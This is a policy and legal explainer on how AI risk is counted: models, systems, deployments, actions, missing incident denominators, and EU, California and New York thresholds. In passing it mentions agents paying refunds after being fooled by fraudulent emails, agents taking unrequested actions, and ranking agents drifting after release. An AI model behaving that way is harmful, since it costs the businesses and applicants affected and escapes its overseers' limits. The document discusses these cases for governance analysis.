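# Units of analysis for AI risk: systems, compute, capabilities, decisions and deployments

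## What is a unit of analysis, and why does it matter?

A unit of analysis is the thing that people count, classify or compare in a study or a rule. In road safety it can be the driver, the vehicle, the crash or the mile travelled. The term comes from social science methodology, where researchers have to decide whether a finding is about people or about the schools, firms and countries they belong to.

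People who assess AI risk must also choose a unit of analysis, and they have chosen differently. Some laws sort AI models by the amount of computing used to train them, and others sort AI products by their use. Testers measure what a model can do, while incident databases count events. The choice determines who has to obey a rule, what number goes into a risk estimate and which harms are overlooked. It also comes early in the regulatory process. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) lists five tasks for any risk-based regulator, taken from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. The regulator must first define to whom or what the risk exists. Only then can it set a tolerable level, assess the risk, sort it into categories and assign resources to them.

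### The terms, in one example

Suppose a developer trains a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce more. The *model* is the trained network without the software around it. It does nothing useful until someone sends it an input and uses the output.

The developer builds three products on this model: an office assistant, a coding tool and a customer-service tool. Each is an *AI system*, meaning a model together with the interface, tools, instructions and safeguards that make it usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) give nearly the same definition, and both allow for "one or more" models in a system. Real counts are therefore messier than in this example, where three products share one model.

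The customer-service tool can read an email, look up the order, pay a refund and write back. The software that lets a model plan, use tools and work over many steps is called a *scaffold*. Engineers sometimes divide this software into parts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's government, calls the control loop a "harness" and uses "scaffold" only for the added tools and memory. For counting risk, one word can cover both.

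The customer-service tool's scaffold and permission to act make it an *agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human approval of each step. An *action* is a step that changes something outside the agent. Paying the refund or sending the reply is an action, but looking up the order is not.

Agents are hard to count because one specification can run as many instances at once. Reid and colleagues treat every running instance, with its own context, as an agent. By that count, a shop that handles 300 emails at the same time has 300 agents, though its software supplier would probably say it has one.

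Now a furniture shop buys the tool, connects it to the order database and lets it pay refunds of up to $100 without a human check. That is a *deployment*: one system in use by one organisation, for given tasks, with given permissions and oversight. A travel agency that buys the same tool and allows refunds of up to $5,000 has a separate deployment of the same system. (Usage varies here too. Bengio and colleagues use "deployment" for the process of putting a system into operation.)

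*Capability* is what somebody can get a model to do, and *propensity* is what the model tends to do in ordinary use. If testers work on their prompts for a week and finally get the model to forge a receipt, they have found a capability, but its propensity to forge receipts for ordinary customers may be close to zero. A model can also have a troublesome propensity without being very capable. Paying refunds that nobody asked for takes little skill, so a model that tended to do it would be a nuisance even if it scored poorly on capability tests.

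Many apparent facts about a model are really facts about a larger system that includes it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write that system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it operates and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Their evidence includes coding agents whose performance changed when designers gave the same model a different set of commands and feedback. S does not include other people the system affects, such as the customers of a shop that uses it. Zhu and Cai exclude affected people on purpose, because such people can suffer the consequences without having delegated anything, and would give them their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. When S is the unit of analysis, the injured party may therefore be outside it.

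### Hazard, harm, risk and exposure

A *hazard* is an event or activity that could cause harm. In the furniture shop, one hazard is letting an agent pay out money after it reads emails from strangers. The *harm* is the resulting loss, such as $80 paid to a fraudster. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the agent falls for a fraud once in 10,000 emails and each fraud costs $80, the expected loss is 0.8 cents per email.

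To get from there to a daily loss, the shop needs its *exposure*, the amount of activity over which harm could occur. At 2,000 emails a day, the expected loss is $16 a day. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur" and recommends measuring it because, when total harm rises, the total alone can't show whether a system may have become more dangerous or people could simply be using it more.

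*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that maps the causal paths from hazard to harm, then estimates how likely and how severe each path is. Each path to harm then becomes a unit of analysis too.

The word "risk" carries some assumptions. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that the law usually treats harm as something that has already happened to somebody, whereas risk concerns possible future harm across whole populations. Risk analysis overlooks individual differences and tends to prioritize harms that are easy to quantify. If a mistaken $80 charge causes a customer to miss her rent, the total includes only the $80, as it would for any other customer. Measuring harm per action instead of per model doesn't fix this, because the numerator still leaves out the missed rent.

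### Three jobs for a unit

A unit of analysis can serve as a trigger for a rule, a measure of harm, or a point of intervention, and each use requires different qualities. A trigger should be easy to check in advance, because a developer has to know whether a rule applies before anything goes wrong. A measure has to rise and fall with the harm. A point of intervention has to be something that someone can change.

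Triggers get most of the attention in law. According to *What Are Frontier AI Models*, by the American think tank Third Way, laws most often define "frontier" models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also considers capability metrics and deployment context as parts of a definition. Other lawmakers start from the decision at stake. The backers of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2022, were concerned with "critical decisions" about people's health, finances or housing.

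The test for whether a rule applies to someone can differ from what the rule requires of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, separate the two questions. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that was vetoed, shows why this matters. It used a compute threshold to determine who was covered, but the duties it imposed were to write safety plans and take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Most supporters defended the threshold as a rough proxy for the next generation of models, not as a measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer a trigger based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, but they accept that some of the resulting requirements could still concern the properties of particular models.

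In Reid and colleagues' scheme, the conditions of a deployment make a failure more likely, the failure occurs, and consequences follow. Prevention controls act before the failure and recovery controls act after it. The furniture shop's $100 limit is a prevention control, and an alert that lets staff reverse a payment within the hour is a recovery control. Reid and colleagues add that the same kind of failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. For example, a travel agency might set its limit at $5,000.

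The same unit need not do all three jobs. Road safety uses a different one for each, where the state licenses drivers, statisticians count deaths per mile, and engineers put a barrier on a dangerous bend. For AI, a law could cover developers by their spending, a regulator could track harmful actions per 100,000, and one shop could fix a problem by adding a refund limit to its settings. People make mistakes when they use a unit chosen for one job to do another, for instance by treating every model under a compute threshold as safe because the law does not cover it.

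### Six harmful actions a day

Suppose 20 organisations use each of the developer's three products, which makes 60 deployments. Suppose the agents in each deployment take 10,000 actions a day, or 600,000 in total, and six of those actions do harm.

| Unit | How many | Harmful actions a day, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 6 |
| AI system | 3 | 2 |
| Deployment | 60 | 0.1 |
| Action | 600,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

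All four rows describe the same six events, but they can lead to different reactions. An official responsible for the developer sees one model causing harm every day, about 2,190 cases a year, and will probably want to step in. The manager of the furniture shop sees one case every ten days, which looks like a matter for the complaints desk. An engineer who looks at actions sees a component that works 99.999% of the time and may well decide to work on something else.

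Their arithmetic is correct, but the averages depend on assumptions worth testing, the first of which is that harm spreads evenly. If all six harmful actions came from one deployment, its rate would be 6 in 10,000, or about 1 in 1,700, and the other 59 would have had no harmful actions that day. It would then make sense to check that organisation's permissions. If all six came from the coding tool, its rate would be 1 in about 33,000, and the tool's scaffold would be the suspected cause. Chance would be a weak explanation even with so few events, because if the three products were equally safe and the events independent, all six would come from the same product on only one day in 243.

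However, the six harms may not be independent. Reid and colleagues warn that when many instances run from one specification, a single flaw can repeat identically across all of them, so one fault might have caused all six harms.

Actions also differ in how much harm they can do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, traces past incidents to tools for irreversible steps, such as sending emails, executing code and modifying databases. But a rate per action counts a courtesy message and a deleted database equally, so a developer could fairly easily lower the rate without reducing harm. If it redesigned its products so that every job took twice as many small steps, the rate would fall to 1 in 200,000, even though the same six people would be harmed.

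As the number of deployments grows, total harm can rise even while the rate per action falls. Suppose that a year later the developer has halved the true rate per action, but the number of deployments has grown from 60 to 240. There are now 2.4 million actions a day, 12 of them harmful, so the public suffers twice as much harm even though each action is half as likely to cause it. A shop choosing a product should care about the rate, while a government that has to deal with the injured should care more about the total.

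### When the denominator is missing

A city with more cases of a disease may just have more people, so epidemiologists divide cases by the population at risk, or by the time for which people were at risk, before making comparisons. This step is often impossible with AI incidents. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical report, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that deployment is growing faster than the capacity to make AI safe. The count rose about 2.4-fold, but if the use of AI grew by more than that, incidents per use fell. The counts alone therefore can't establish the paper's conclusion.

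The numerator also has problems. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) draws on public disclosures rather than a sample of deployed systems or agent runs, so a vendor that reports its failures diligently looks worse than one that does not report them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many incidents. It adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event.

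Some researchers have tried to supply the missing denominators. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the number of incidents with self-driving cars by the autonomous miles in California's official records, which are a good denominator. For deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), it substitutes the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers have given to the main open-source tools. Stars are a much weaker denominator because a person can star a tool and never run it, or run it ten thousand times. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports that for most types of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public.

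Social scientists call a related mistake the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among their members. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle where literacy was already high. Similarly, organisations that grant their AI agents wide permissions might have less harm per deployment, perhaps because they are big firms with good security staff. That would not show that wide permissions make any given action safer.

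### The units in use

| Unit | Who uses it | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, sorted by use | EU lawmakers, in the AI Act | Trigger |
| Model, sorted by training compute | Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York | Trigger |
| Company | Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their proposal; US financial regulators | Trigger |
| Capability | AI developers and outside testers | Measure; trigger for developers' own safeguards |
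| Consequential decision | Backers of the Algorithmic Accountability Act | Trigger |
| Deployment | Reid and colleagues; organisations that run agents | Place to intervene |
| Action | Engineers and researchers who track what agents do | Measure; place to intervene |
| Path to harm | Jackson and colleagues; other risk modellers | Measure; place to intervene |

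## What counts as one AI system under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts duties on companies that supply or use AI systems. A company first has to work out whether its product is an AI system, and then whether the product's use makes it "high-risk", the class with the heaviest duties short of a ban. The Act has detailed rules for both steps. It has much less detail on how many systems a product with several parts counts as, so companies have to rely on draft guidelines from May 2026.

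### The definition in Article 3(1)

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the Act's definition into seven elements. One is that the system must be "machine-based", meaning that it runs on hardware and software. This rules out almost nothing, since the guidelines count quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute.

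An AI system must also be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A system fails this requirement only if people control everything it does by hand. A chatbot that never acts unprompted still meets it, because the chatbot works out its own output after a person types something. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning its behaviour may change through self-learning while people use it. The word "may" makes this optional, so a system that learns nothing after its release still qualifies.

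Next, the system must have "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer might write an explicit objective into the code, such as a score to maximise, while an implicit one is apparent only from how the system behaves. The Commission distinguishes objectives from the *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider specifies, including its setting and conditions. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks.

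Inference is the criterion that usually decides whether software counts as an AI system under the Act. The system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, which separates AI from software that only executes rules people wrote. A spam filter trained on labelled emails meets this criterion, and so does an early expert system for medical diagnosis, in which programmers encoded doctors' knowledge and the program reasons from a patient's symptoms. An AI system in the legal sense therefore need not contain a trained model. However, the Commission excludes some systems that infer only in a narrow way, such as those that speed up well-established optimisation methods.

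The last two elements concern the system's outputs, which can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and which must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. An agent that pays refunds plainly meets both.

None of these elements determines where a system ends. Both a CV-ranking model behind a web page and a larger hiring product that contains it fit the definition, which leaves open whether they count as one system or two. The Commission draws the boundary by looking at what the parts are for.

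### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6, an AI system can become high-risk through product safety law or through its use.

The product route depends on Annex I, a list of EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route. According to its preamble, a system has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only helps a lift use less energy would not have a safety function, even though it runs inside a regulated product.

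The use route depends on Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area count. In employment, point 4(a) covers systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems for decisions about people already at work, such as promotion and dismissal. A use that is not on the list is not high-risk by this route, however much harm it could cause. The Commission can change the list only through a formal procedure.

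Neither set of rules applies yet. The 2026 regulation moved the start date for the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the Annex I rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

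### Intended purpose

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, even if the provider could have foreseen it. The provider has to classify the system before release, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. It is less clear how far the Act applies to models still in testing.

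The most detailed official reading of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission took comments until 23 July. It has promised to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. It had not published one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

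Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The office assistant from the earlier example would be high-risk if its developer sold it for "any office task" and a customer could easily use it to shortlist job applicants. A line in the terms of service that forbids using it for recruitment would not help if the sales video showed the assistant sorting CVs. The limits have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the materials.

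Two identical pieces of software can fall into different classes because their brochures describe different uses. Intended purpose is a practical trigger because the developer can check its own documents before release, and an inspector can read them too. But it is a poor measure of harm. If an assistant wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant loses the same job whether or not the brochure mentioned recruitment.

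Article 25 partly closes this gap. If the developer excludes recruitment and the furniture shop uses the assistant to rank job applicants anyway, the shop has changed the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The shop may then take on the duties of a provider, though a shop without a compliance department may well not notice that it has them.

Systems that use the same technique, or even the same model, can also be treated differently because their purposes differ. In the draft, a system that ranks candidates for a recruiter is high-risk, while one that ranks vacancies for a candidate and shows the result only to that candidate falls outside point 4(a).

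Adding a human to the process does not change an AI system's risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot alter what a system is for, and that human oversight is already required for high-risk systems. One of its examples is a background-check tool that labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. An employee formally reviews the files, but in a busy hiring round the employer may drop the "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files.

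### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

Some systems have a use in Annex III but do so little that lawmakers let them out of the high-risk class. The provider has to show that the system meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
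- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

Whether a program is exempt depends roughly on whether it only handles information or also judges it. A program that files visa documents under "identity" or "travel itinerary" can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful".

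The Act has no separate test of how dangerous the system is. In the Commission's reading, a system that meets one condition may leave the high-risk class even though "certain risks might remain", and a system that meets none stays in it. The conditions serve as a proxy for risk, much as a compute threshold does for models.

A system that *profiles* people cannot use the exceptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. The draft's example is a tool that looks for odd patterns in a firm's past hiring decisions. The tool would normally meet the condition on past decisions, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

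Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies. They must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Since the 2026 changes, they can supply less information when they register, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains. Market surveillance authorities can check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

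### A recruitment product with four parts

Suppose a software company sells a hiring product made up of three agents (a parser, a ranker and a scheduler) and an orchestrator, a program that gives the agents work and passes results between them. A furniture shop that uses the product advertises for a warehouse manager and gets 400 applications. Its owner types "fill my interview slots for next week". The orchestrator sends the CVs to the parser, the parsed data to the ranker and the top 20 names to the scheduler.

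| Part | What it does | Class on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Turns CVs into entries in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Ranker | Scores each applicant against the job description | High-risk |
| Scheduler | Finds free times and sends invitations | Exempt |
| Orchestrator | Passes work between the agents | Depends on how it works |

The parser almost exactly matches an example in the European Commission's draft, a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. The Commission exempts this system as a narrow procedural task but cites the lettered condition for preparatory tasks; either condition is enough for the exemption. The parser would lose the exemption if it also produced a "competence profile" that affected who made the shortlist.

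The scheduler is exempt too, because arranging times and sending reminders does not help select anyone. The ranker falls under point 4(a), and no exception applies because it uses personal data to predict how well each applicant would do the job. The ranker may also be subject to the restrictions on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

The draft has no example of an orchestrator. If this one is a short script that calls the agents in a fixed order, it is probably not an AI system, because it only follows rules that a programmer wrote. If it is a language model that can relax the ranker's criteria when it judges the shortlist too short, it influences who gets an interview and is high-risk for the same reason as the ranker.

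The Commission would treat several AI systems as one if they serve a combined purpose or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It explicitly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The exemptions for individual modules then no longer apply, so the hiring product is a single high-risk system, including its parser and scheduler. The company could not limit its assessment to the one or two modules that would be high-risk if counted separately.

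The Commission's stated reason is to stop companies from escaping the rules by splitting up a product. There is also a good engineering reason, which is that some faults are only visible to someone who follows an application through the whole product. Suppose the parser can't read two-column CVs and drops the most recent job from eight of the 400. The ranker then works as designed and puts those eight people near the bottom. A tester who gave the ranker clean data would find nothing wrong, and nobody would have to test the parser if it were exempt.

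The boundary is still uncertain in places. The Commission allows exemptions for procedural functions that are "genuinely separable" and do not feed into the decision. A company could sell the scheduler as a separate product, have a recruiter paste in the names, and probably keep the exemption. But elsewhere in the draft, the Commission denies the exemptions to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not that part affects the decision. Read literally, this makes the scheduler high-risk whenever it is part of an agentic system. The passage cross-references a paragraph about natural persons, however, so it may just need editing.

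It is also unclear what happens if the shop buys the three agents from three companies and connects them itself. The combined system must have a provider, and the shop is the obvious candidate, though it has written no software. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility in such cases.

### Why the Act has no category for agents

The Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's official position, given in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* on its help desk site, is that no definition is needed. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, which has its own rules, and usually has an interface, which makes the whole an AI system, so the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". For example, agents that deal with people have been subject to the Act's transparency rules since 2 August 2026.

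Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, also find that agents meet every element of Article 3(1). They think lawmakers deliberately created no separate category for agents because they wanted a definition based on function, which would not need updating whenever the technology changed. The Commission's description of the meaning of "agent" as "blurry and still evolving" supports that choice.

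A stronger argument against a legal category for agents is that the vast majority, as Nannini and colleagues observe, have the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. The factors that matter for regulation are the field an agent works in, the kind of external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. In their classification, a recruitment agent is high-risk, while a customer-service agent mainly faces transparency and data protection rules unless it becomes part of credit or insurance decisions. A legal category for agents would put the ranker and the scheduler in the same class because both call tools. It would probably also encourage vendors to add a confirmation button and argue that their product was no longer an agent.

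Neutral wording has not always been enough. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk, but the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. Agents could force a similar addition. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on testing their safety and security. The Future Society, a non-profit, concluded in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues that the coming technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

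### When the system changes after its assessment

A high-risk system undergoes a conformity assessment before release, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. The result is useful only if the system people later use is still the one the provider assessed. The Act therefore requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose. In effect, the Act treats the modified system as a new one.

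This is fairly easy to apply to ordinary software, because somebody has to release a new version, but an agent can change without a new release. For example, the ranker might record which candidates the shop's owner chose to interview and use those records to improve its next shortlist. If the owner favours people who answer emails within the hour, then after six months the ranker could be marking down slow repliers, including parents who can only write in the evening, even though nobody has edited the code or the brochure.

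Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift. The legal problem is to distinguish expected adaptation from substantial modification. If the provider planned for the ranker to learn from the owner's choices and assessed the possible effects, the change may count as expected. Otherwise, the shop may be using a system that no one has assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act.

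The conclusion depends heavily on the word "untraceable". A provider could save a copy of the ranker's notes each week and run the same 200 test CVs through the ranker every month. It would then see the scores of slow repliers fall and could reset the notes. Providers can also turn learning off, since the definition doesn't require adaptiveness. Either option would cost money or reduce performance, but both seem feasible for a product with one well-defined task.

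Nannini and colleagues also want providers to start by listing every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person for an agent, before classifying its design. The hiring product's list would be short, because the product only reads CVs, writes to a database, checks a calendar and emails applicants. The list would also show changes that the brochure might not, for example if someone gave the ranker a web search tool and it began to look up applicants on social media.

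The method is harder to apply to an open-ended agent, such as an assistant with a web browser and a command line that does whatever its user asks. "Run a command" is one line in the list but covers anything from renaming a file to deleting a company's records. The legal scholars whom Nannini and colleagues review see a wider mismatch, because they think the Act assumes a discrete product with a stable level of risk and fixed roles for the companies involved. But an open-ended agent uses tools that other firms can change at any time, and each new tool can bring new risks. A customer who connects those tools does part of what the Act expects of a provider.

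Intended purpose doesn't help much either. If the provider describes the assistant as suitable for any task, the draft guidelines treat it as high-risk, and the provider has to assess uses it can hardly list. If the provider excludes every use in Annex III, the high-risk rules don't apply, but a customer may still be able to rank applicants with it.

A provider can more easily limit what such an agent can access. Nannini and colleagues argue for keeping an agent's privileges to a minimum and enforcing the limits outside the language model, so that the agent can't override them. An assistant without access to personnel files can't use them to rank anyone, whatever its user asks. But with many agents, the customer grants that access after the provider has finished its assessment.

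## What do compute and company-size thresholds count?

The EU's high-risk rules depend on what a provider intends its system for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. For these models, EU lawmakers set a threshold based on the amount of arithmetic done in training, regardless of how the model is used. Lawmakers in California and New York also count training arithmetic, but their threshold is ten times higher and they add a test of the company's revenue.

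### Estimating training compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Writers on AI policy sometimes confuse FLOP, which is an amount of computation, with FLOP per second, which is a speed.

A language model consists of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For most large language models, this formula gives a good estimate:

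FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). The training software then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the American states' threshold of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

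The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula and a second method based on hardware. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. In one of the Commission's examples, each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that speed. With 16,000 such chips, training the example model would take about 53 days. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company has, and how long it used them, can therefore check whether a reported figure is plausible.

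Providers may estimate compute using any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

Deciding which operations to count is harder. The Commission counts fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider discards. It doesn't count safety tests or failed experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several cases that a legislature would have to settle. If a training run crashes and engineers restart it from an earlier copy, does the lost work count? If a model keeps learning after release, is all of its use training? They worry that states will answer differently, so that a model could be over the threshold in one state and under it in another.

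### The EU's two lines

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify a *general-purpose AI model*, the AI Act's category for models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's test is that training took more than this amount of compute and that the model can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose the number by looking at eight models with roughly one billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The example model's training compute is 360 times the threshold.

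The test is only an indication. The Commission does not consider a model general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, but it does count a smaller model that is good at many things. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

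The duties become heavier at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It therefore treats the model as posing *systemic risk*, which is large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins because developers plan their computing in advance.

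A provider can rebut the presumption, for instance with benchmark results showing that its model is well behind the leaders. It carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept good safeguards as a rebuttal because, in its view, a capable model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of what the law requires the provider to do about them.

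The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its benchmark results, the tools it can use and its reach in the EU market. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A widely used model could therefore have the same duties as one trained with much more compute. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

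Although the Commission has the power to change the 10^25 figure, its *General FAQ* still gave the same number in April 2026.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that downloads someone else's model and trains it further may become the provider of a new model. The Commission's indicative threshold is extra training that uses more than a third of the original compute. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of parameters stays the same, so by the formula above the company would need to train on more than 5 trillion additional tokens.

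Ordinary customers will fall far below the threshold. If the furniture shop fine-tuned the model on 100,000 old emails of 500 tokens each, it would use about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/100,000 of the threshold.

The Commission added a fallback because many developers don't disclose their training compute. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the example model would become a provider if it didn't know that figure for the original model, but not if it did.

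The Commission counts everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the first and biggest stage of training) as the same model. Extra training by the original developer therefore doesn't create a new model, however much compute it uses. In the EU, one "model" may be a long series of releases with quite different abilities.

The one-third rule assumes that a bigger training run causes a bigger change in risk. This is doubtful, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take only a small set of examples. The Commission's underlying principle is broader and covers any modification that significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the one-third threshold now, but expects more to do so later.

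### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a *frontier model* as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (the statute is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a *frontier developer*. A frontier developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

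All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

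The revenue threshold was a compromise. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million and let the Attorney General adjust who was covered, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Legislators raised the threshold and removed that power to address opponents' concerns.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a much-changed version on 27 March 2026. The first version combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has the same compute and revenue tests as California's law but differs in some details. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research, and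 large developers must pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier law.

The developer of the example model would have no duties under the California or New York law, however large its revenue, unless it had another model above 10^26. In the EU it would have the full set of systemic-risk duties.

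A company that fine-tunes another company's model is in a less certain position. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. If Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service, it may have to add Alibaba's training compute to its own. Alibaba hasn't disclosed that figure, so neither Airbnb nor the state can calculate the total. If it were more than 10^26, Airbnb would technically be a large frontier developer. In the EU, the one-third rule would almost certainly exempt Airbnb.

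Curl thinks the cumulative reading fits the statute better. But the statute's definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which could mean that only Airbnb's own share counts. That reading also creates a problem, because a company could avoid the law by building on a downloaded model and still sell a product close to the frontier. Curl suggests that California count the cumulative total but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business.

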